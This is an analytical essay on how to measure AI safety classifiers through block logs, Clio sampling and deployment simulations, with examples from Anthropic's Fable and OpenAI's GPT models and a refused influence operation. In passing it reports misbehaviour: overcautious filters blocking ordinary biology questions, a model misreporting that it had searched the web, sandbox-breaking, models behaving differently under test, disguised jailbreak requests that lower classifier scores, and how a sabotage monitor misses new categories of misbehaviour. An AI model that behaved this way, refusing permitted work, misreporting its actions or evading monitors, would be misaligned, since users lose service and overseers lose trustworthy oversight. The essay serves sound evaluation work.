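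Later changes reduced the number of blocks. In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules its biology classifier learns from and retrained it (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* then announced a reduction in cybersecurity blocks for users of Claude Code, the company's coding tool. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that early testing of Fable 5.2 found about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks than with Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

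### The safety margin

A classifier scores some harmless requests as high as some harmful ones. Anthropic deliberately sets the threshold low enough to block many requests that are probably harmless. It calls these requests the safety margin, and it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

The margin also protects against jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around the safeguards. Suppose a request for malware would score 0.90, but disguising it lowers the score to 0.60 (invented figures). A filter with a threshold of 0.70 would let the disguised request through, while a threshold of 0.50 would still block it, along with every harmless request that scores between 0.50 and 0.70.

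After the model's return, Anthropic published the four categories that its cybersecurity classifiers are trained to distinguish. The classifiers should block prohibited uses, such as ransomware, and high-risk dual uses, such as penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses). They also block a large fraction of low-risk dual uses, such as scanning public systems, though Anthropic doesn't consider these highly concerning. The fourth category is benign work, such as debugging, which Anthropic says is probably blocked by mistake when it is blocked.

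Anthropic said the Amazon technique reached only the safety margin. Every model the company tested, including the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

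The margin can change from one version to the next. Anthropic chose a wider cybersecurity margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was more capable, yet reports fewer false positives than at Fable 5's launch. This is possible because a better classifier mistakes fewer harmless requests for harmful ones. But Anthropic also allows Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities, though not to develop exploits for them, so some requests that Fable 5 would have blocked are now allowed. The 60% fall in cybersecurity blocks is therefore partly due to the policy change, and a log that records only the number of blocks doesn't show how much of the fall came from better accuracy.

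### What an 85% fall in blocks means

The following example uses invented numbers, apart from the size of the fall, which matches Anthropic's figure for biology.

| Biology blocks in one month (all invented) | Total | Concerning | Harmless | Concerning share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old filter | 10,000 | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| New filter | 1,500 | 95 | 1,405 | 6.3% |

The number of concerning requests barely changed. Chance alone moves a count of about 100 up or down by 10 or so from month to month, so the drop to 95 means very little. Someone who saw only the totals might wrongly conclude that people had largely stopped asking about dangerous biology, or, from the last column alone, that dangerous requests had become six times as common.

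The total says so little because it is the sum of two very unequal parts. If *H* is the number of harmful requests and *N* the number of harmless ones, then

blocks = H × sensitivity + N × (1 − specificity)

When nearly all blocks are false alarms, the total number of blocks mostly measures specificity, the share of harmless requests that the filter lets through. Here, blocks of harmful requests fell from 100 to 95 and blocks of harmless requests fell from 9,900 to 1,405, so harmless requests account for 8,495 of the 8,500 fewer blocks.

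The new filter makes the log more useful. A reviewer would have to read about 100 of the old blocks to find one concerning request, but only about 16 of the new ones.

Anthropic has described its own 85% figure in two ways. In August, it said that total biology-related fallbacks across its products fell by 85% in testing. In the Fable 5.1 announcement, it said that the safeguards fire 85% less often on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. The first description also covers requests from professional researchers, which Fable still sends to Opus. If that description is right and the tests used comparable traffic, the new filter would block at most about 15% of the requests that caused biology fallbacks in the launch version. Under the second description, the share could be much larger.

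A change in the filter can also distort the ratios that drug safety analysts use. If nearly all of Fable 5.1's blocks were for cybersecurity or biology, the reported falls of 60% for cybersecurity, 40% for biology and 55% overall are consistent only if cybersecurity made up about three-quarters of the blocks. Out of 100 blocks, 75 for cybersecurity would fall to 30, and 25 for biology would fall to 15. Biology's share would rise from 25% to 33%, so Fable 5.2 would have a PRR for biology of 1.33 compared with Fable 5.1, even though it had fewer biology blocks and its users had asked the same questions.

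### Comparing rates between classifiers

Fable's figure of just under 5% looks very high next to those for Anthropic's earlier classifiers. The first generation raised the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points, according to Anthropic, and the two-stage version on Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 0.05% of queries. But these are shares of queries, and the figure for Fable is a share of sessions. If a session has *k* requests and the filter blocks each one independently with probability *q*, the share of sessions with at least one block is

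1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

If every session had 20 requests (an invented figure), *q* would only have to be about 0.26% for the filter to trigger in 5% of sessions. That is about five times the Sonnet 4.5 rate, whereas comparing the published figures directly gives a hundredfold difference. The conversion is rough because biology questions tend to cluster in the same sessions, and because a conversation stays on Opus after a fallback unless the user switches back, so later questions may never reach Fable's filter.

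The earlier classifiers also covered only weapons questions, while Fable's cover hacking and, at launch, covered almost all of biology. Fable's classifiers would therefore block more requests even if they were just as accurate.

### Over-blocking as a failure

A block log is much better at revealing false alarms than missed attacks, because every harmless request the filter blocks leaves an entry. A reviewer who read a few dozen biology blocks from Fable's first week would almost certainly have noticed the problem.

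*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an outside test from that period, suggests what the reviewer would have found. The tester sent Fable 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard collection of exam questions, 15 from each of eight subjects. The filter blocked 43 of them, including a question about natural selection in giraffes. Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

| Subject | Questions blocked out of 15 |
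|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| Mathematics, philosophy, econometrics | 0 in each |

The test's headline finding is that the filter blocked high-school biology questions more often than virology questions. With so few questions, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in ten, so it is weak evidence that the filter treated schoolwork as more dangerous. The difference between biology and mathematics is far too large to be chance. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes a similar result on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test. Fable's score fell from 93% to 56% when the testers counted refusals as failures, which suggests that it refused about 40% of the questions.

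The count for computer security was zero, but Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told CSO that Fable's safeguards rerouted his routine work on incident response and forensics. The exam questions test knowledge, and the classifier probably reacts more to practical tasks.

*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that other users complained about the safeguards stopping long sessions mid-task. A fallback to Opus is a mild inconvenience for someone who wants a symptom explained, since Opus can usually do that. It is a bigger problem when the user chose Fable because the task is too hard for Opus. In the outside test, a block appeared as an error message with no answer from Opus, and the tester warned that one such error could halt a job involving several agents.

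Anthropic knowingly accepted these drawbacks. Its tests indicated that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon capabilities they could not find elsewhere. It also expected skilled attackers to present dangerous work as ordinary research, which a narrow filter would be more likely to miss. The alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months for everyone, including the majority who never ask about biology. That is a reasonable argument for a broad filter at launch, provided the company narrows it quickly. The first big reduction in biology blocking came after two months, and the model was unavailable for nearly three weeks of that time.

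The policy also makes "false positive" ambiguous. Anthropic intended to block nearly all biology at launch, so the giraffe question was a correct block under its rules but a false alarm by ordinary standards. A reviewer who checks only whether each block followed the rules would find hardly any failures. The log should therefore have two fields, one for whether the request fell within the filter's rules and one for whether it was concerning. Over-blocking would then appear as many blocked requests that fell within the rules but were harmless.

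A third field should identify the text that triggered the block. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including web search results, files and stored memories. A student whose search returns a virology paper may be blocked without having typed anything about viruses, and an investigator should not treat the block as evidence of what the student wanted.

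### Publicity and new products

Reports of drug reactions can also rise or fall when the drug's risk has not changed. The CDC's 1994 notice about rifabutin and uveitis asked doctors to report cases, so it probably produced some of the reports that followed. Drug safety researchers use the term notoriety bias for the tendency to report a reaction more readily because the drug is already known for it.

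The large number of reports from lawyers about the HIV drug tenofovir shows how much publicity can increase reporting. Mass litigation is an extreme case, though, and an ordinary safety warning may have much less effect. A rise in reports after a warning is also hard to interpret, because doctors who have read it will recognise real cases they would previously have missed.

The Weber effect is more doubtful. It is the claim that reports on a new drug peak at the end of its second year on the market and then decline. Weber described it in 1984 based on a single class of drugs. Hoffman, Dimbil and colleagues (2014) looked for it in US reports on 62 drugs approved between 2006 and 2010. Reports rose for the first three quarters and then stayed fairly steady for the next 13, according to Fierce Pharma's *Contrary to popular belief, side-effect reports on new meds keep a steady pace*, so there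 was no general decline after two years.

*Adverse event reporting with selective serotonin-reuptake inhibitors* found no consistent pattern over time in reports on one class of antidepressants. Reports on fluoxetine peaked in its third year and again in its tenth and twelfth, while those on paroxetine and sertraline rose five to eight years after launch. There was also a possible peak one to two years after regulators approved a drug for a new condition, although this needs confirmation. Correcting every new drug's reports for Weber's curve would introduce errors into most of them, although some drugs may well follow it.

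AI developers should likewise be wary of assuming that blocks follow a standard curve after launch, but they have good reason to expect extra blocks when a model is new or in the news. The outside test alone would have added 43 entries to Anthropic's log without any harmful intent. Constantin quotes a joke that Fable "still refuses to answer how babies are made", and people who read it may have tried the question. When the model returned in July, Anthropic also invited security researchers to look for cybersecurity jailbreaks and submit them through the bug-reporting service HackerOne. Their attempts would produce blocks that look very similar to those from real attacks.

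The mix of users changed too. Subscription plans included Fable 5 at launch. After its return, most subscribers could spend up to half their weekly allowance on it until July 7, and then had to pay with usage credits. People who only wanted to try the model probably left then, while professionals with difficult tasks stayed. Dividing blocks by requests corrects for having fewer users, but not for changes in the kinds of requests they send.

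Anthropic also began charging for some blocked requests, including those its biology classifier stops before any output, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. Users who pay for each failed attempt will probably retry less often, so the number of biology blocks could fall even if the filter and the number of people seeking harm stay the same.

### Analysing each version separately

The simplest remedy is to store the filter's version and threshold with every block, and to calculate rates and ratios separately for each version. The date of a block doesn't reliably identify the version, because updates don't reach every product at once. Anthropic's August update went first to its own apps and developer platform, and later to Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Until the clouds received it, their customers would have had between six and seven times as many biology fallbacks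 as app users with identical requests, if the 85% reduction applied equally to both groups.

In the next example, this creates a false signal. The update reaches cloud customers late, so most of their blocks come from the old filter.

| Blocks (all invented) | Cloud: biology / other | Apps: biology / other | PRR for cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old filter | 900 / 900 | 300 / 300 | 1.0 |
| New filter | 15 / 100 | 600 / 4,000 | 1.0 |
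| Both together | 915 / 1,000 | 900 / 4,300 | 2.8 |

Within each filter, biology makes up the same share of blocks for both groups. But adding the rows together gives a PRR of 2.8 and a chi-squared in the hundreds, which easily meets the criteria of Evans and colleagues. An analyst who relied on the combined figures could waste weeks looking for a biology problem among cloud customers.

Splitting the log leaves fewer blocks in each table. The Mantel–Haenszel method, a standard technique in medical statistics, recovers some of the lost precision by combining the tables without mixing them:

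combined ROR = Σ(aᵢdᵢ / Nᵢ) ÷ Σ(bᵢcᵢ / Nᵢ)

Here *i* is the filter version, and the other letters mean the same as in the earlier tables. In this example, the combined ROR is exactly 1. The method assumes the true ratio is about the same under every version. If it isn't, the analyst should report the versions separately.

Analyzing each filter's counts separately prevents false comparisons, but it doesn't show whether misuse rose or fell when the filter changed. To find out, the developer needs to run both filters on the same traffic. Suppose the developer used the old filter in July and the new one in August, with the counts from the earlier biology example. The developer then runs the new filter on a stored copy of July's traffic.

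| All figures invented | Old filter: total / concerning | New filter: total / concerning |
|---|---|---|
| July traffic | 10,000 / 100 | 1,200 / 76 |
| August traffic | not run | 1,500 / 95 |

The fall from 10,000 to 1,500 can now be divided into two steps:

1,500 / 10,000 = (1,200 / 10,000) × (1,500 / 1,200) = 0.12 × 1.25

The new filter cut blocks by 88%, and then a change in users' requests raised them by 25%. The results for concerning requests are more worrying. The new filter catches only 76 of the 100 that the old one stopped in July, and the number it catches rose by a quarter in August. These two changes almost cancel out, which is why the counts of 100 and 95 looked similar. Without the rescoring, the developer would have missed the weaker filter and a probable rise in misuse.

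The calculation depends on reviewers having found all the concerning requests. If they haven't, they should focus on the requests that only the old filter blocked. In this example there are at least 8,800 of them, and 24 are concerning. A reviewer who read 300 at random would have about a 44% chance of missing all 24. Starting with the requests that the old filter scored highest would probably work better.

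The sample for rescoring must also include traffic that the old filter let through. Rescoring only the old blocks is enough if the new filter is strictly narrower, but Fable's July cybersecurity classifier began to block requests that the old filter had passed, and those would not be in the old log. The results will still be imperfect, since people would have written different follow-up messages if the other filter had been running.

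Anthropic deletes most Fable traffic after 30 days, so it would have to rescore a sample within that time or run the old and new filters side by side for a few weeks, with only one able to block. For longer comparisons, a developer can keep a permanent set of test requests, some harmless and some harmful, and run every new version on it. The 120 exam questions would be a reasonable start for the harmless half.

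## Clio and production sampling: checking a filter against unfiltered traffic

Running an old and a new filter on the same traffic reveals the requests that only one of them catches, but not the harmful requests that both miss. To find those, the developer needs to audit a random sample of all traffic, including what the filters passed.

### Why reading the blocks is not enough

Suppose a filter checks a million requests in a week and blocks 4,000 of them, or 0.4%.

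| Requests in one week (all invented) | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| Passed | 111 | 995,889 | 996,000 |
| Total | 1,111 | 998,889 | 1,000,000 |

The filter blocked 1,000 of the 1,111 harmful outputs, so its sensitivity is 90%. A reviewer who reads all 4,000 blocked outputs learns that a quarter of them are harmful, but can't calculate the sensitivity without also counting the 111 harmful outputs that the filter didn't block.

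Reading a sample of the passed requests helps only if the reviewer weights them correctly. Suppose reviewers read every blocked request and 1% of the passed ones, and find 1,000 harmful requests among the blocked and one among the passed. That one came from a 1% sample, so it represents about 100, and the filter's estimated sensitivity is 1,000 / 1,100, or 91%. Without the weighting, the estimate would be 1,000 / 1,001, or 99.9%. Medical researchers call this error verification bias. It arises when patients who test positive are more likely to get the definitive examination, so most of the test's misses go undetected.

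The expensive part is the reading, since nearly every passed request is harmless. Anthropic gave this work to a model.

### How Clio groups conversations

Clio is Anthropic's system for finding patterns in large numbers of conversations without having people read them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A model reads each conversation and extracts what the paper calls facets, such as the language and the task the user wanted done. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details.
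2. A second model turns each task description into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The k-means algorithm then sorts the embeddings into clusters. It assigns each one to the nearest of a fixed number of centres, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats.
3. A model reads a sample from each cluster and writes a title and a short summary.
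4. The system arranges thousands of clusters into a hierarchy, which staff can browse as a map and colour by, for example, the share of refusals.

For general research, Clio discards clusters from only a few accounts, and a model removes any summary that still contains private information. Safety investigators skip both steps and can trace a cluster back to its accounts, so Anthropic allows only a small number of authorised staff to see their results.

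In a test on 19,476 synthetic transcripts with known topics, Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Real conversations are probably messier. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, so a million would cost under $500.

### What the classifier check found

Anthropic used Clio to check its own safety classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues took a random sample of conversations from Claude.ai, the company's consumer app, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet give each one a concern score from 1 (least concerning) to 5. Across clusters of conversations, the average concern score had a correlation of 0.71 with the share of conversations that the classifiers had flagged.

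A correlation of 0.71 shows reasonable but not close agreement. Differences in concern account for roughly half of the variation in flag rates (0.71² is about 0.5). The correlation also doesn't measure accuracy within a cluster. If half of the conversations in a cluster are harmful, a classifier that flags only the harmless half has the same flag rate as one that flags only the harmful half.

The clusters where the two measures disagreed were more useful. A high flag rate with low concern suggests false alarms, and Tamkin and colleagues found several groups of them. The classifiers often flagged requests for résumé help, perhaps because résumés are full of personal details and the classifiers are meant to detect attempts to track or target someone. They also flagged harmless programming questions that touched on security or networking, and combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons characters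 and monsters, which list weapons, attacks and damage.

A low flag rate in a cluster of highly concerning conversations suggests that the classifiers are missing violations. They often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text, although Anthropic's rules forbid explicit content in any language. They flagged 60% of conversations in a cluster about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sex and violence, and 31% in a cluster about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes.

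The 31% figure doesn't measure the classifiers' sensitivity, because some conversations in the cluster may have broken no rule and the model may have refused others. Still, a block log would not have revealed the translation problem, because the conversations that showed it were missing from the log.

The check's main weakness is that it treats a model's score as the truth. Tamkin and colleagues report that the score was highly reliable in their tests, but a disguise that gets past the classifier may also get past Claude. The conversations in which testers had a model refer to chemical reagents as food flavourings might have had both a low flag rate and a low concern score, and the comparison would have shown agreement. Having people label a few hundred conversations, chosen at random rather than from cases where the two systems disagreed, would give some idea of how often both miss the same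 harm.

Clio's second weakness is that it can miss rare events. One person planning an attack does not form a cluster, and Tamkin and colleagues say Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. The filter misses that Clio did find were mostly explicit fiction, which is common enough to form clusters.

### Accounts that broke no rule one conversation at a time

Clio also found abuse unlikely to appear in any block log. In one large cluster, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the individual conversations violated Anthropic's policy. Staff investigated the accounts and concluded that someone was coordinating them, which the policy forbids, so they removed the accounts.

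Accounts in a second network all used the same complicated prompt to get sexually explicit role-play. Those conversations broke the rules, so a filter could have caught some of them, but Anthropic says it banned the accounts for coordinating, not for the content. The keyword accounts would have added no entries to a filter's log, but coordinated accounts that do trigger a filter can mask other signals in the log.

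Anthropic used Clio in a more open-ended way when it expected surprises. In October 2024, it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer, and then ran Clio on conversations in which Claude used one. Before that year's US elections, it also ran Clio on conversations about politics and voting. Most of the election-related activity it removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which Anthropic's rules prohibited.

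Other companies have since built similar systems, and researchers have used them to study education, work and health. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) found that the layered protections in such systems do not reliably keep private information out of the summaries. Clio is now called Anthropic Insights, and in August 2026 Anthropic presented a pilot programme that lets outside researchers run studies on Claude usage data.

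Outside access would be valuable for checking filters, because a company that uses its own model to grade its own classifiers has a conflict of interest. But the results in the 2024 paper cover only consumer conversations, and a system like this can't sample text that the developer never stored.

### OpenAI's forecasts from real conversations

OpenAI also samples ordinary traffic, but uses it to predict how often a new model will produce content that breaks OpenAI's rules. It takes users' conversations with the current model, deletes the last reply from each, and has the new model write a replacement. An automatic grader then labels the replacements, and the share labeled as breaking a rule is the forecast.

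OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, estimates that 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns with GPT-5.6 Sol would violate the harassment policy. It predicts about as many violations overall as with GPT-5.5. The two statistically significant changes were a rise in sexual content from 0.05% to 0.07% and a fall in bad responses on mental health from 0.03% to 0.02%. The significance test was loose and flags about one in ten unchanged categories by chance.

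The harassment figure of 8.6 per 100,000 is far lower than in earlier cards, almost certainly because the measurement changed, much as Fable's block counts fell when Anthropic replaced a filter. The forecast in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), where the company piloted the method, works out at 47 per 100,000, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) put it at 56. OpenAI changed its simulation pipeline considerably after the GPT-5.5 card. When it ran GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol through the new pipeline, it found no significant difference between them in harassment.

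These forecasts estimate error rates in average traffic, which tests on difficult prompts cannot measure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, reports that Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on prompts chosen because earlier models handled them badly, but notes that error rates on those prompts do not represent average traffic.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, checked the forecasts for several GPT-5 models against what happened after release. When the true rate of a violation changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the simulation correctly predicted a rise or a fall in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for the difficult prompts. The simulation got the direction right 84% of the time when categories that the difficult prompts don't cover were included.

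Predicting the rate itself was harder. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. For GPT-5.4, the researchers compared the simulation with a simple forecast that every rate would stay the same as with the previous model. The simulation was more accurate in only 11 of 20 categories and no better overall. Williams and colleagues give two main reasons. Many rates were similar for the two models, and the simulation had a fixed bias that mattered most where rates had changed little. Rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more in 11 categories, and the simulation was more accurate in eight of those.

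The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 turns and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues traced most of this error to differences between the simulation and the real product. They estimate that without those differences, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. OpenAI seems to have made progress since. In the GPT-5.6 card, rates from a simulation of GPT-5.5 were typically within a factor of 1.2 of that model's real rates. But because the pipeline had changed, OpenAI could not fairly test the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5.

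The method's forecasts could also be used to estimate an output filter's sensitivity, though OpenAI's cards do not discuss this use. The forecasts estimate how often the model writes violations before any filter acts, which the filter's log does not show. If a model produced 50 violations per 100,000 turns and the log contained 35 genuine ones (invented figures), the filter's sensitivity would be about 70%. The grader and the filter would have to define a violation in the same way, and a factor-of-two error in the forecast would make the result nearly worthless. A developer could avoid the forecasting error by grading the current model's real outputs instead.

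An outside auditor could attempt a rougher version. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, the public collection of conversations that Kireyev used to study refusals. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, a surprisingly small increase given that the conversations date from 2023 and 2024.

### Sampling from blocked and passed traffic

To measure sensitivity directly, reviewers must read both blocked and passed requests, but a simple random sample wastes most of their time. In the invented week above, 10,000 requests drawn from all traffic would include about 11 harmful ones, of which the filter would have blocked ten and passed one. One miss is too few for a reliable estimate.

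Stratified sampling can find more harmful requests with the same amount of review. The developer divides the traffic into groups and samples more heavily from those where harmful requests are likely. The developer then weights each harmful request that reviewers find by the number of requests it represents. The filter's own score is a convenient way to form the groups.

| Stratum (all figures invented) | Requests | Reviewed | Harmful found | Each counts for | Estimated harmful |
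|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 4,000 | 400 | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Passed, score 0.30 or above | 16,000 | 1,600 | 8 | 10 | 80 |
| Passed, score below 0.30 | 980,000 | 8,000 | 0 | 122.5 | 0 |

Reviewers again read 10,000 requests, but now they find 108 harmful ones. The estimated sensitivity is 1,000 / 1,080, or 93%, which is close to the true 90%.

By the rule of 3, the zero in the last row, from 8,000 requests, is compatible with a rate as high as 3 / 8,000, or about 370 harmful requests in that stratum. Sensitivity could then be as low as 69%, even ignoring the sampling error in the other two rows. Well-disguised requests are also most likely to be in this stratum, because a good disguise lowers the score. A developer that audits only the requests just under its threshold will find many misses with little effort but learn nothing about the users who disguise their requests best.

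A model could read all 980,000 low-scoring requests and pass the suspicious ones to human reviewers. If it wrongly flagged one harmless request in a thousand, the reviewers would have about 980 false alarms to read, plus however many of the 31 real misses it flagged. That is far less work than reading 8,000 requests at random, and it covers the whole stratum. Reviewers should still read some of the requests the model cleared, because it may have overlooked some misses.

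### Correcting a count for the filter's errors

Sometimes a developer can count what the filter blocked but cannot read it, for instance under a zero data retention agreement. If the developer knows the filter's sensitivity (*Se*) and specificity (*Sp*) from other tests, it can still estimate the prevalence *p*, the true share of requests that are harmful.

Dividing the earlier formula for blocks by the total number of requests gives the share that the filter flags, *f*:

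f = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

Solving for *p* gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

p = (f + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

In the invented week, the filter had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.7%, and it flagged 0.4% of requests. The estimated share of harmful requests is therefore 0.001 / 0.897, or about 0.11%, which matches the 1,111 harmful requests in the million, but this estimate depends heavily on specificity.

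| Specificity | Estimated prevalence (0.4% flagged, 90% sensitivity) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.44% |
| 99.8% | 0.22% |
| 99.7% | 0.11% |
| 99.6% | 0 |
| 99.5% | −0.11% |

At a specificity of 99.6%, false alarms alone would account for every flag. At 99.5%, they would account for more flags than there were, so the estimate would be negative. A negative estimate means that either the developer's figure for specificity is wrong or this week's traffic differs from the traffic used to measure it.

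A difference of 0.1 percentage points in specificity therefore separates a real problem from none, and measuring specificity that precisely takes a very large test. With 10,000 harmless requests and 30 false alarms, the 95% interval for specificity runs from roughly 99.6% to 99.8%, so the prevalence could be anything from zero to 0.22%. To measure specificity to within 0.01 percentage points, the developer would need more than a million requests it knew to be harmless. Even then, a figure measured on consumers might not hold for a hospital or a bank, where users ask different harmless questions.

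When reviewers can read the blocks, there is a better way. They can estimate the harmful share of the blocks directly, which removes specificity from the calculation:

p = f × (harmful share of blocks) / Se = 0.4% × 25% / 90% ≈ 0.11%

Reading 400 blocks would let us estimate the harmful share at between about 21% and 29%, and the prevalence at between 0.09% and 0.13%. So a few days of reading gives a more precise estimate than a million test requests. This is a strong practical reason to let either the developer or the customer read at least a sample of what the filter blocks.

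### Seeded tests

Both formulas require the filter's sensitivity. The easiest way to measure it is a seeded test, in which the developer sends known harmful requests and counts how many the filter stops. If the filter stops 90 out of 100, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity is roughly 83–94%. Across this range, the Rogan–Gladen estimate in the example above would change only from 0.12% to 0.11%. A hundred test requests are therefore enough to measure sensitivity, but specificity may require more than a million, because nearly all traffic is harmless and even a tiny error rate on it produces many flags.

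The GPT-5.5 card contains a good example, although it concerns a monitor for misbehaving coding agents and not a filter for users' requests. The monitor rates severity from 0 to 4. OpenAI tested it on two sets of staged sabotage, where it caught 100% and 99.1%. OpenAI then ran it ten times on each of 21 real transcripts that staff had labelled as severity 3, and it gave the right severity or higher 97.6% of the time. On 63 borderline transcripts, the figure fell to 69%. The 97.6% is less certain than it looks because the 210 runs covered only 21 transcripts. Even a monitor that caught all 21 could have a true miss rate of 13%.

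Seeded tests can't cover kinds of misuse that nobody has thought of. To estimate how much this matters, OpenAI removed one category of misbehaviour at a time from its monitor's instructions and ran the monitor on examples of that category, as if the category were new. The monitor still gave 95% of the severity-3 cases a rating of at least 2, but it rated fewer than half of them 3. OpenAI's reviewers mainly read transcripts rated 3 or 4, so they would have missed most of the "new" misbehaviour even though the monitor's ratings indicated a problem. The company said it was developing further stages to pick out unusual cases with lower ratings. Any developer could run the same test on a misuse filter by deleting one category and checking how the filter classifies requests in that category.

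Measured sensitivity also depends on the mix of planted requests. Suppose, for illustration, that a filter stops 98% of blunt requests and 40% of disguised ones. A test set with 10% disguised requests gives a sensitivity of 92%, but if half of the real harmful requests are disguised, the true figure is 69%. Developers tend to know more about blunt requests because those make up most of the block log, so a test set built from old blocks will overstate the filter's sensitivity.

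Planted requests should also look like ordinary traffic. Williams and colleagues had a model classify conversations as tests or real use. It correctly identified at least 98.9% of the transcripts in each group of standard tests and misclassified about 5% of real conversations as tests. This difference may not affect a safety classifier, but a model that behaves better when it detects a test will refuse more planted requests than real ones. Rewriting real conversations and sending them through ordinary accounts would reduce the problem, provided the developer labels those accounts in the log.

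### How large a sample rare harms require

The rule of 3 also gives the sample size needed to catch a rare event. A random sample of about 3/*p* requests has a 95% chance of including at least one event that happens at rate *p*. Measuring the rate takes a far larger sample. The relative error of a count of *k* rare events is about 1.96/√*k*, so estimating the rate to within 20% requires about 96 events, or a sample of about 96/*p* requests.

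| True rate of the harm | Sample to find at least one | Sample to measure the rate within 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 96,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 960,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 9.6 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 960 million |

Human reviewers can read the 3,000 conversations in the first row, but a reviewer who reads 300 a day would need 1,000 working days for the 300,000 in the third. OpenAI estimated 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 turns. A rate that low is at about the limit of what even an automatic grader can measure well, because estimating it to within 20% would take about 1.1 million turns.

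The most serious harms may be much rarer. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million (the chance is about 10%). They suggest the same remedy as for filters, which is to sample more heavily where failures are likely and then correct for the oversampling. That works if the developer can guess where to look. If a new model can do something its predecessor could not, such as operate a new tool, the old conversations may contain nothing that would prompt a failure involving that ability, and sampling more of them would not reveal it.

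## A refused influence operation and 832 banned accounts: what logs reveal about emerging misuse

Random samples are unlikely to include misuse by one person or a small group. Developers usually find this misuse when something draws attention to an account and an investigator reviews the account's other activity. OpenAI and Anthropic have published results of such investigations.

### The plan that ChatGPT refused

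In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. She had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of China. OpenAI's February threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), links the user to Chinese law enforcement.

The plan had six parts. Fake accounts would spread negative comments about Takaichi, and people posing as foreign residents would email Japanese politicians to complain about her stance on immigration. Other parts were to stir up anger about living costs and US tariffs, accuse her of far-right leanings, and spread positive comments about life in Inner Mongolia.

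ChatGPT refused, but the user returned at the end of October and asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead. The report covered five of the six parts, omitting Inner Mongolia. OpenAI believes the operators probably used Chinese models running on their own computers, according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026).

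The user mostly used ChatGPT to edit reports like this one. The reports concerned "cyber special operations", the user's term for covert campaigns against critics of the Chinese Communist Party at home and abroad. According to one report, the user's province had 300 operators, and others mentioned similar teams elsewhere. Together, the reports referred to over 100 tactics, such as filing false complaints to get dissidents' social media accounts suspended. CyberScoop's *Chinese group's ChatGPT use reveals worldwide harassment campaign against critics* points out that all of this came from a single account.

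A log of refusals would have contained little more than the planning request. An investigator could have learned the target and the intended methods from it, but not that the campaign went ahead or that hundreds of people were involved. That information was in routine editing requests, which ChatGPT answered. It would also have been wrong to count the refusal as a harm prevented.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts that also had a mix of refused and answered requests. ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident, for one group, but it wrote comments for the same group blaming data centres for higher electricity prices. The other group asked ChatGPT to design a system for monitoring public opinion online. ChatGPT gave general advice on storing the data but no ideas for collecting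 it, so a yes-or-no refusal field in the log would misrepresent the reply.

### Matching the reports to activity online

The user might have been exaggerating to impress superiors, so OpenAI's investigators searched the internet for traces of what the reports described.

| What the user described | What the investigators found |
|---|---|
| A hashtag calling Takaichi a "right-wing symbiont" | The same hashtag in small numbers on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv from late October 2025 |
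| A website called "pro-Japan exhibition hall" that exposed personal details of over 20 dissidents | A site with that name in its logo, which OpenAI had linked to a Chinese operation in 2024 |
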